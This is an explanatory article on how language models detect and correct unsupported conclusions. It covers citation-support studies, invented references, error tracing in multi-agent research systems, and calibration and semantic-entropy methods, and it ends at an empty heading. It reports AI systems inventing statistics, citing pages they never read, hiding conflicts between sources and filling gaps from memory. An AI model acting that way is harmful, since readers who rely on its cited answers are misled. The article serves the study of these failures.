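# How language models check their own conclusions: flagging unsupported claims, tracing them to sources, and consulting data or people before revising

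## What is an unsupported conclusion, and how does a model check for one?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next, a skill it learns from a very large body of existing writing. On its own, it can draw only on what it retained from that training. In retrieval-augmented generation, software first searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model, which can then cite them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes one such system, OpenScholar, which answers scientific questions from a large collection of open-access papers.

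A conclusion is unsupported when the documents a model cites don't justify it, alone or together. This can happen when a model combines several documents, even if every document is real and every citation leads to the right place. Citations make an answer easier to check, but they don't guarantee that its conclusions are supported. Researchers have developed ways for a model, or a second program working with it, to mark unsupported conclusions, look for further evidence or ask a person, and then correct the answer.

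Suppose a user asks about a drug, and the search finds two studies. In source A, the drug lowered blood pressure in an eight-week trial. In source B, people with lower blood pressure had fewer strokes. The model drafts the answer "The drug prevents strokes" and cites both.

Nobody in either study gave people the drug and counted strokes. Source B describes an association, and people with low blood pressure may also be younger or exercise more, which could account for the difference. Eight weeks is too short to know whether the fall in blood pressure lasts. The drug might also do some other harm that cancels the benefit. A reader can therefore accept everything in A and B and still doubt the draft. The technical term here is entailment: a passage entails a claim when a reader who accepts the passage must accept the claim. (A claim is one statement in an answer that a reader can check by itself.)

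A similar real case appears in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared model-written conclusions with those of Cochrane reviews, in which experts collect and weigh the studies on a medical question. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote that high-quality evidence showed that the DASH diet, an eating plan designed to lower blood pressure, reduced both risk factors and cardiovascular disease itself. The Cochrane reviewers had found the effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive, and had rated the certainty of the evidence low to very low.

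### Support and truth

Whether a claim is supported depends on the evidence at hand, not on whether the claim is true. As the drug example shows, a claim can be supported but false, or true but unsupported.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by A and B** | "The drug lowered blood pressure in an eight-week trial." The trial was sound. | The same sentence, but a faulty monitor produced the readings and blood pressure never fell. |
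| **Not supported by A and B** | "The drug prevents strokes." A five-year trial that the search missed shows that it does. | The same sentence, but the five-year trial shows no effect on strokes. |

A checker that reads only A and B can at best identify a claim's row, and it needs information from another source to identify the column.

Research papers often use other words for this distinction. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) reserves "faithfulness" for consistency with the supplied source and "factuality" for agreement with world knowledge, while "hallucination" can mean a failure of either. *FaithBench* (2024) gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odorless would be true but unfaithful to the passage.

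Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formalize the distinction in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Let *R* be the reference material and *c* a claim. Then *R* ⊨ *c* means that *R* gives sufficient evidence for *c*, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* means that *R* contradicts it. *R* can fail to support a claim without contradicting it, as sources A and B do with the stroke claim. Under a support criterion, an answer fails if any of its claims lacks sufficient evidence in *R*. Under a truth criterion, it fails only if a claim contradicts *R* or makes a specific factual statement that is untrue. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from *R* therefore fails the support criterion but passes the truth criterion.

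### Kinds of synthesis error

A synthesis error is a conclusion drawn from several sources that goes beyond or contradicts what they establish together. It differs from two better-known faults, inventing a fact and inventing a citation. The model would have invented a fact if the draft had put the reduction in strokes at 31%, a figure in neither source. Jung and colleagues found agents doing this, reporting precise effect sizes that appeared in no document they had retrieved. An invented citation refers to a paper that does not exist. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) mentions an earlier test in which at most 52% of model-generated references matched a real article. A reader can expose a false citation by looking it up and a false figure by searching the source for it. Neither check would expose the error in the stroke claim, because both papers exist and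 each contains the finding that the model took from it.

A conclusion should count as supported if the sources together justify it, even if none of them states it. If one source classes a drug as a diuretic and another establishes that every diuretic increases urine output, then the drug increases urine output. Wikipedia's no original research policy is stricter, allowing "A and B, therefore C" only where a reliable source has already published the same argument about the topic. Its example uses two facts, that the United Nations aims to keep the peace and that the world has seen 160 wars since its founding. Joining them with "but" suggests that the UN has failed, while joining them with "and" and writing "only 160 wars" suggests that it has succeeded. The policy is sensible for an encyclopedia but too strict for a literature review, where people want new conclusions.

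One common kind of unsupported conclusion is an overgeneralisation, which states a finding more broadly than its source does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three forms of it in 4,900 summaries by ten models. A summary may drop the quantity and make a claim about a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"). It may change a result from the past tense to the present, so that a finding about one sample reads as generally true. Or it may turn a finding into a recommendation. They compared each summary with its original text but did not assess whether the original's own generalisations were warranted, so their study measures whether summaries are supported by their sources, not whether they are true. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests a possible cause of overgeneralising, as two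 leading models interpreted unquantified statements like the one about parental warmth more broadly than the scientists who write them may intend.

A claim can overstate duration or causation as well as the population it covers. Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, list twelve patterns of overclaiming that their software looks for in draft medical reviews, including a "long-term survival benefit" claimed from 12-month data and causal verbs applied to observational studies. They have not yet measured how well the software finds these patterns. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which concerns clinical claims backed by quotations, says a claim inflates a quotation's scope only if the quotation states a narrower one. If the quotation doesn't address the point, the claim is an unsupported addition. An editor can fix inflated scope by restoring the missing condition, but an addition needs evidence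 from elsewhere.

The stroke claim mainly illustrates a different error, joining findings that do not combine. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this unsupported composition. One of their examples is a report's claim that three techniques for making AI models more efficient would together let models grow very large without a similarly large increase in response time. Each technique had improved efficiency in particular settings, but the cited documents contained no test of all three at once, and each technique adds some overhead. A cruder version of the error mixes up the sources themselves. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) records answers that credited one paper with the content of another, and *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) describes answers that merge two competing candidates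 even though the right one was in the retrieved text.

A model can also hide a conflict between its sources. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) asked the search service Perplexity whether everyone should get vaccinated. It retrieved reliable documents with differing views but replied that vaccination "is strongly recommended" for everyone, without mentioning allergies or other medical exceptions. Many automatic checkers would pass this answer because they require only one document to support each claim. In an example from the paper, six claims all pass on that basis, although four of them also have a document against them. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) points out that the reader sees the selected answer but no sign of the disagreement behind it.

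Finally, a model can treat missing information as evidence that something doesn't exist. Lin and Yeh give the example "No difference in mortality was found", a sentence based on two trials with 200 participants, which may be too few to reveal a real difference. In the drug example, source A might not discuss side effects, and a careless draft would state that the drug has none. To prevent this, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* instructed the model to write "Not established by the provided sources" wherever evidence was absent.

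These kinds overlap. "The drug prevents strokes" combines two findings, turns an association into a cause and extends an eight-week result to years. Better search does not remove these errors. When Jung and colleagues read 20 randomly chosen logs of models at work, they found failures of synthesis in 18 and failures of search or source selection in 6. The sample is small, but some of the models overstated the certainty of the evidence even when they had the relevant Cochrane review.

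### From draft to release

A full checking process has seven steps, though many systems skip or merge some of them. The first step is drafting, and search can already go wrong here because it commonly ranks documents by similarity of content. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a paper refuting a treatment and a paper supporting it can look equally similar to the query, because both mention the same treatment and symptom. The model may also write from search snippets without opening the documents. In Singha Roy and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the pages it cited.

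Next, software splits the draft into claims. Jung and colleagues have a model break each sentence into single facts, replace words like "it" and "this group" with what they refer to, fill in missing comparisons and conditions, and discard facts that are irrelevant or repeated. But splitting can remove the inference that needs checking. Suppose the draft had read "The drug lowers blood pressure and therefore prevents strokes." A careless split yields "the drug lowers blood pressure" and "lower blood pressure goes with fewer strokes". Both pass, and the faulty inference that the drug prevents strokes is never checked. Singha Roy and colleagues avoid this by extracting the report's conclusions whole, with their stated scope and confidence.

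The model or a separate checker then flags each claim that it judges unsupported or probably wrong. Recall is the share of wrong answers that get flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of right answers that get flagged. Both rates are needed to evaluate a checker, because one that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless.

Valjakka and colleagues' data show that recall and the false alarm rate depend heavily on what the checker is told to look for. A human annotator had judged 300 answers from Llama-3-8B for truth and found 134 of them wrong. When GPT-5.4 was told to judge whether a short reference answer supported each one, it flagged 133 of the 134 wrong answers but also 110 of the 166 right ones, for a recall of 99% and a false alarm rate of 66%. When it was told to judge truth instead, it flagged 121 of the wrong answers and 20 of the right ones, so recall fell to 90%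 and the false alarm rate to 12%. Much of the difficulty came from true details that were missing from the reference. In a related test, deleting the added material cut the false alarm rate from 52.9% to 23.2%. For a literature review, though, support may be what the checker should judge.

After flagging a claim, a model gives an explanation. One useful kind is a label on each statement. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* required models to mark statements as direct findings, author interpretations or inferences across articles. The stroke claim would be labeled an inference across articles, so a reader would know where to look. A fuller explanation gives the claim's provenance, a recorded link to the exact passages, data and inference steps it is based on.

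Many models also write a chain of thought, working through intermediate steps before they answer. This often improves performance on multi-step problems, and people can read the steps. For the drug, the steps might go from the trial to blood pressure to strokes, and a reader could see which step was weak. But the text may be a plausible justification that has little to do with how the model reached its answer. The model could have learned the stroke claim from advertisements in its training data and still written the same argument. A faithful explanation reflects what led the model to its answer, and readers cannot recognise one by its fluency.

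The next step is to query a datastore or a person. A datastore is any collection the model can query, such as a document index, a database or the web. Here the model should look for trials that counted strokes among people taking the drug. A poor query returns more papers like A and B, and if a query returns nothing, the model may take that as proof that no such trial exists. Asking a second model doesn't help if it reads the same material. Rasheed and colleagues observe that reviewer agents often share the writer's evidence, so they confirm that a report is consistent but miss errors made earlier.

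In deferral, the model instead hands the question or the draft to a person. Lin and Yeh require this at five points, including when grading evidence and interpreting results. They concede that nobody has yet tested whether this oversight makes their system's output more accurate, and a hurried reviewer may approve the draft without checking it.

The model then revises its answer, either without new information, which is called intrinsic self-correction, or with external feedback from a datastore, a tool, another model or a person. Singha Roy and colleagues compared the two methods on research reports by Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, scored against expert-written criteria. Revision without new information raised the scores by 0.4 and 1.1 points, differences that chance could explain. Revision with the full text of the cited documents raised them by 4.1 and 9.7 points. The criteria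 cover the general quality of a report, so these gains do not measure how many unsupported claims were removed.

Revision can also introduce errors. The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If 80 of 100 answers are right, revision with a 40% repair rate and a 10% harm rate corrects eight answers and spoils eight, so 80 are still right. A good revision of the drug answer would keep both findings and drop the inference. It would say that the drug lowered blood pressure over eight weeks, that people with lower blood pressure have fewer strokes, and that neither study tested whether the drug prevents strokes.

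Finally, the system releases the answer, with or without visible flags, or withholds it. Rasheed and colleagues want systems to block unverified claims from passing into later work. The effect of such a block depends largely on what counts as verified, and Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, warn that self-critique and search do not by themselves guarantee an independent check. If the five-year trial exists but the search missed it, a system that withholds every unsupported claim will withhold a true and useful one.

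## How often do cited answers go beyond their sources?

Even the best models often cite sources that don't support what they say. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research questions on the web and write cited reports, then compared each cited statement with the page it linked to. Among the 11 commercial models, the share of citations that supported the statement ranged from 39% to 77%.

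The questions came from DeepResearch Bench, whose tasks call for long reports, and BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can track down obscure facts. Software split each report into sentences and paired them with their links. Three tests then checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the statement, and whether the page supported the statement's facts, figures and dates. A language model judged each of the last two. A pair failed the third test if the page contradicted the statement, if the page lacked the information, or if the model was uncertain, so a statement could fail and still be true.

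| Model | Attempts that produced a cited report | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
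| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

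GPT-5.4's citations almost always link to a working page on the right subject, but the page supports the statement less than half the time. A quick look at the link is therefore likely to reassure readers even when the page doesn't support the claim.

The three open-source models (Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B) rarely produced a cited report, so their figures are based on little data. Onweller and colleagues list 130 queries, but success rates such as 83.3% and 16.7% can't come from 130 attempts. These rates are possible with 30 attempts, in which case Pixtral Large's 51% comes from five reports.

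The true support rates could be higher than the published ones. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, for the relevance judge. They don't say whether the support judge received the same shortened text, though their pseudocode passes the same page content to both. If it did, a statement drawn from the middle of a long page would fail even though the page supports it. The method also applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any that the model took from somewhere else. It also tests each page separately, so both citations in the earlier diuretic example would fail, although the two sources together justify the conclusion.

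The test may also undercount unsupported statements, because the judge could pass a statement that was consistent with the page but not entailed by it. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand but published no rate of agreement, so the size of these errors is unknown.

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a more forgiving test in *DeepTRACE*. They counted a statement as supported if any source the system listed supported it, even if the system hadn't cited that source for the statement. In August 2025 they put 303 questions to nine public search and research services. OpenAI's deep research mode with GPT-5 did best, with 12.5% of its relevant statements unsupported and 79% of its citations accurate. In the research modes of Gemini, You.com, Copilot and Perplexity, 54% to 98% of relevant statements were unsupported.

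These numbers are rough. The model that judged support agreed only moderately with human annotators (correlation of 0.62 over 100 checks). The software also failed to read about 15% of the pages, so a statement that rested on a paywalled article could count as unsupported. Some figures also look odd. GPT-5's research mode scores exactly 87.5% on three measures, and Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text. Still, both studies establish that systems differ enormously, so no single rate describes cited answers in general.

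### Invented references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a different fault, invented references, on a much larger scale. They audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. They looked up each reference's title in scholarly databases, then searched Google Scholar for those they couldn't match.

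Some real references fail such a search because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so Zhao and colleagues treated the failure rate from before the spread of language models as ordinary error and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. Assuming that the trend held to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025. When journals later published bioRxiv preprints, 85% of the invented references remained.

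Audits without such a baseline can be badly wrong. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, first reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced to any source. A second check, against the papers' source bibliographies, found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Most of the original figure came from errors in the audit software. Invented references are still becoming more common, however. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a separate audit of biomedical papers, which found invented references in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026.

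The low rate of invented references that Zhao and colleagues found is no reason to expect a low rate of unsupported conclusions. A paper would pass their audit even if none of its references supported the sentences that cite them. Their estimate also describes submitted papers, which the authors may have checked, whereas Onweller and colleagues tested what models wrote unaided.

### Does more searching make citations worse?

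Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two models could search. They capped tool calls, meaning requests to an outside program such as a search engine, at seven levels from 2 to 150. The table gives the share of citations that supported their claims.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
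| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Link and relevance scores stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues don't report how many citations each percentage is based on, and many of the percentages are consistent with counts of a few dozen, so GPT-5.4's last drop, from 37% to 17%, could be partly chance. The overall decline is harder to attribute to chance because it appears in both models and at nearly every step.

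They attribute the decline to information overload. As pages pile up, the model can still pick out relevant ones but increasingly mixes up which page each fact came from. The stable relevance scores fit this explanation, but they also fit others. A model that can make only two calls has little to report and can stay close to the wording of a page or two. With 150 calls it can write about many more specifics, some of them hard to support, and the experiment didn't hold the claims constant. Longer reports may also contain longer uncited stretches, which the method assigns to the next citation. And if the 5,000-character cut applied to the support test, deeper searches could have lowered the scores by turning up longer documents. More than half of GPT-5.4's total decline came between 2 and 10 calls. Ten calls is a modest load for such a model, so a change in what it wrote seems at least as likely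 a cause as overload.

A better test keeps the sources the same and varies how much of them the model reads. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) did this with a small model that runs on a laptop. The model wrote cited briefs on 63 research questions and was given between 400 and 1,500 characters of each source. Providing more text raised the share of supported claims from 45% to 58% when a search had found the papers, and from 37% to 58% when the papers had been chosen in advance as the right ones. A second automatic judge confirmed both increases.

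So more text can help, at least when the model starts with very little. But 1,500 characters is only about 250 words, far less per source than a research agent may read, and the number of sources didn't grow. Chaganti also cites evidence for overload. In WebCiteS, a 2024 study, citations got worse when models received full pages instead of selected excerpts. A 2026 study found that small models were worse at recovering the same evidence from a long input than from a short one. Overload could plausibly explain part of Onweller and colleagues' result, but their experiment can't separate it from other explanations.

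### Relevant pages that don't support the claim

Some of the gap between relevance and support begins with the search, because the two common ways of ranking passages do not test for entailment. One counts the words that a passage shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. The other uses a model to convert the query and each passage into embeddings, long lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts are about similar things. A search system may use either method or both.

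In a search for whether a drug prevents strokes, the plan for a trial that hasn't started would rank high because it discusses the drug and strokes together. So would an editorial calling for such a trial, a study that found no effect, and a news story repeating the claim. A results table that lists "cerebrovascular events" by treatment group might rank lower, although it alone contains the evidence. A model is even more likely to cite a source that doesn't support its answer when it has already produced the answer and searches only for something to cite, since almost any page on the topic will seem to fit.

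Chaganti's experiment measured how much a search can miss. Each question came from a real paper, and the right sources were the works that the paper's authors had cited. All of them were in the collection of 1,062 documents. The search combined both ranking methods but found fewer than half of the right sources, and the model's briefs cited about 40% of them. (Some of the other papers it cited may have been perfectly good evidence, since authors don't cite everything relevant.)

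Better search would fix only part of this. When Chaganti gave the model the right papers directly, it cited more of them but still misstated what they said. At 1,500 characters per source, 58% of its claims were supported, the same share as with ordinary search results.

Models also cite pages they haven't read. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, had GPT-5 sort the failures of search agents into types. In 20 of 100 BrowseComp tasks, GPT-5-mini's main failure was relying on the short excerpts in search results without opening the page. An excerpt can show that a page is on topic but omit the condition or negative result that determines whether the page supports the claim.

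### Where errors enter a research system

Deep research systems usually divide the work among several agents, each a model with its own task. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies designs in which searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Errors can enter a claim or its citation at every handover.

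To find out where, Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, rather than with the original web pages. If the material didn't support a sentence, they recorded a hallucination. If it did, they checked whether the agent had relied on material that carried no citation, left its own sentence uncited, or kept only some of the citations the sentence needed. GPT-5 mini judged the sentences, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

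About 1% of the sentences in single-page summaries by a system called MS-Agent were faulty, compared with 62% in Nvidia's AI-Q, where the search agents summarized all the pages from a query together. The two systems run on different models, which may explain some of the gap, but the comparison suggests that merging sources is much harder than summarizing them one by one.

Hirsch and colleagues traced the errors in AI-Q's final reports and attributed 85% to the orchestrator and 15% to the researchers. Yet the researchers made mistakes in 71% of their sampled sentences, compared with only 31% for the orchestrator. Many of the researchers' faulty notes never reach the report, which explains some of the difference. The tracing method may explain more. It works backward from the report and stops at the first agent at fault, so if a researcher and the orchestrator both mishandled a claim, it attributes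 the error only to the orchestrator.

Only about 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. In the rest, the material it had received supported the sentence, but the citations were missing or incomplete. A missing citation can be fixed by adding a link, whereas a hallucinated claim should be deleted. In TrajectoryKit, which uses a smaller model for every agent, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Typically, the orchestrator attached a precise, made-up statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

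A claim made up early on can also pass through the whole chain of agents. In one of Hirsch and colleagues' examples, a searcher invented a claim, and the researcher and orchestrator then reproduced it accurately. Checking either later agent's output against the material it was given would reveal no error.

These findings suggested letting AI-Q's orchestrator read excerpts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes. In a trial of this change on 50 queries, the share of claims with supporting citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the share of accurate citations rose from 88% to 94%. The standard errors were two to four points, so chance could explain either gain.

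Yu and colleagues found that when a task required something an agent had no evidence for, the agent sometimes filled the gap from memory. Training may encourage this if it rewards guessing. They recorded such unsupported material in 25 of 100 runs of a research system running on GPT-5 and 80 of 100 runs of another running on Step-3.5-Flash. The difference could come from the models or from how the systems organize their work. The judge also found that the agents had ignored conflicts between sources, or relied too heavily on one source, in 10 runs of the first system and 23 of the second.

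### Newer models

The support rates in this section are for GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, Claude 4.5 and 4.6, Gemini 3 and 3.1, and open models of similar age. Comparable rates for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 don't appear to be public. The results available for these newer models mostly measure something other than whether sources support the cited answers.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that the model had a 4.2% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions by the firm Artificial Analysis. This was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) similarly describes the model as the least likely to hallucinate. But a test of single facts doesn't measure errors in synthesizing information.

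OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations in which users had reported mistakes. This evaluation tested factual accuracy on deliberately difficult cases and didn't measure how often cited sources supported the model's claims. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried Fable 5.2 and the later GPT-6.2 Astra on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and neither met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. That judgment covers their work as a whole, so it doesn't isolate citations either.

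Onweller and colleagues' results give little reason to assume that the newest models cite more accurately, although these models may well do so. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, support rose from 52% to 59% for Claude Sonnet but fell from 77% to 54% for Claude Opus, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

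## Can a model tell that its own answer is wrong?

A model can catch some of its own errors without looking anything up, but it usually misses most of them. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions and then judged its answers. It flagged about a third of the wrong ones.

Researchers have studied four signals that need no outside evidence: the probabilities a model assigned to its words, the confidence it states, disagreement among repeated answers, and patterns in its internal activity. All four can help separate right answers from wrong ones, but they work less well on mistakes the model makes every time.

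Most of the experiments use short factual questions, so they test whether a model can detect a false answer, not an unsupported one. If a model is confident that the drug in the earlier example prevents strokes, its confidence score gives no reason to flag the claim, even if the two sources don't support it.

### Token probabilities

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer *s* to a question *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which researchers usually write as a sum of logarithms:

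log *P*(*s* | *x*) = Σ log *P*(*sᵢ* | *s*₁ … *sᵢ*₋₁, *x*)

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so longer answers tend to score lower. A common way to correct for length is to take the geometric mean over the tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is its cube root, about 0.71.

Checking the probabilities a model assigns to its answer takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway. But they mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model that reliably identifies the capital of France may still divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris". A popular misconception can also receive a high probability because the training text repeats it often.

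Training a model to be a helpful assistant makes the probabilities it gives its answers less trustworthy. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. To measure calibration, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its number of answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports this average gap for six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It was about 6 percentage points before assistant training and 22 points for the chat versions, although the chat versions answered more questions correctly.

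### Stated confidence

A model can also be asked how confident it is in its answer, and it can reply with a percentage or a phrase such as "somewhat high". In a third method, called P(True), the software prompts the model to judge whether the answer is correct and reads the probability it assigns to the token "true". When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried all three methods, the chat models were again worse calibrated than the versions without chat training in every comparison.

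They also found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on whose answer it appears to be. They showed a model the same answer twice, once as its own earlier reply and once as part of the user's message. On average, confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. They therefore recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how likely it is to be right.

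That advice is based on an unusual test in which the researchers asked about all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Under those conditions, lowering confidence in every answer improves calibration, even if the model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Calibration is also not enough for flagging wrong answers. A model that is right 75% of the time and states 75% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

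*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests more recent models using the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and always stating 50% confidence would score 0.25. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did better, at 0.103, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from the same generation, scored 0.367. Strong models were underconfident on questions that nobody could know the answer to. They reported 25% confidence, the level reserved for "I don't know", though their guesses were right much more often than that.

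### Disagreement among repeated answers

If a model is guessing, it may give a different answer the next time it is asked. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At zero it always picks the most likely token, and at higher values the same question can produce different answers.

SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, uses this to check long answers. According to *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025), the model writes a main answer at temperature zero, then several more at temperature one. Software splits the main answer into sentences and compares each with the extra answers. It can measure how similar the wording is, estimate the probability of a contradiction, or ask a model whether the sentence holds. A sentence that the other answers don't support gets a high score for suspected error.

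Semantic entropy applies the same idea to meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers and put two in the same cluster if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer. The probability of a cluster *c* is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it, and the semantic entropy is

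SE(*x*) = −Σ *P*(*c* | *x*) ln *P*(*c* | *x*)

with the sum running over all the clusters. If the token probabilities aren't available, the share of samples in each cluster can stand in for *P*(*c* | *x*), and Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler version works about as well.

One of their examples is the question of what the drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is the protein variant KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answers G12D. Suppose that ten samples come out in one of these ways:

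| Ten sampled answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × G12C (right) | −1 ln 1 | 0 |
| 6 × G12C, 3 × G12D, 1 × G12V | −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.90 |
| 10 × G12D (wrong) | −1 ln 1 | 0 |

Asking a model the same question several times shows when its answers differ. But this method measures only whether the answers agree, so ten identical wrong answers get the same score as ten identical right ones.

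Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for plain entropy over token sequences and 0.70 for P(True). The models were from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which are now old. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy may be smaller today.

The method must be adapted for longer text, because a model may write about someone's family in one sample and their career in the next without being unsure of either. Farquhar and colleagues therefore extracted 150 separate claims from biographies by GPT-4. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, then measured the variation in new answers to those questions. This also detected errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

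Sampling has other drawbacks. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reports that it usually requires five to ten extra answers per question. Clustering can also go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some samples gave the full date of a television launch and others gave only the year, and the method wrongly treated the difference as uncertainty.

The more serious difficulty for research reports is that every sample draws on the same documents. If a model wrongly concludes from two studies that a drug prevents strokes, it may well do so in ten samples out of ten. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages from their models because the models made too few errors to study when they had the passages. Their results therefore don't establish how well the method finds bad syntheses.

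### Reading the model's activations

While it processes text, a model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token at each of its many layers. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists, *h*, and estimates the probability that the answer is wrong. A common form is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to answers they have marked right or wrong. The probe then needs only one answer and almost no computing time. But it needs access to the model's internals, which users of commercial services rarely have, and it may learn patterns specific to its training questions. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a probe of this type performed worse on questions from a different collection.

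*Semantic Entropy Probes* instead trains the probe to predict semantic entropy from the activations. On Llama 2 7B, these probes did better than ones trained on right and wrong answers, but worse than methods that need ten times as much compute. They presumably also miss errors that the model always makes, as semantic entropy does.

### Errors that a model always makes

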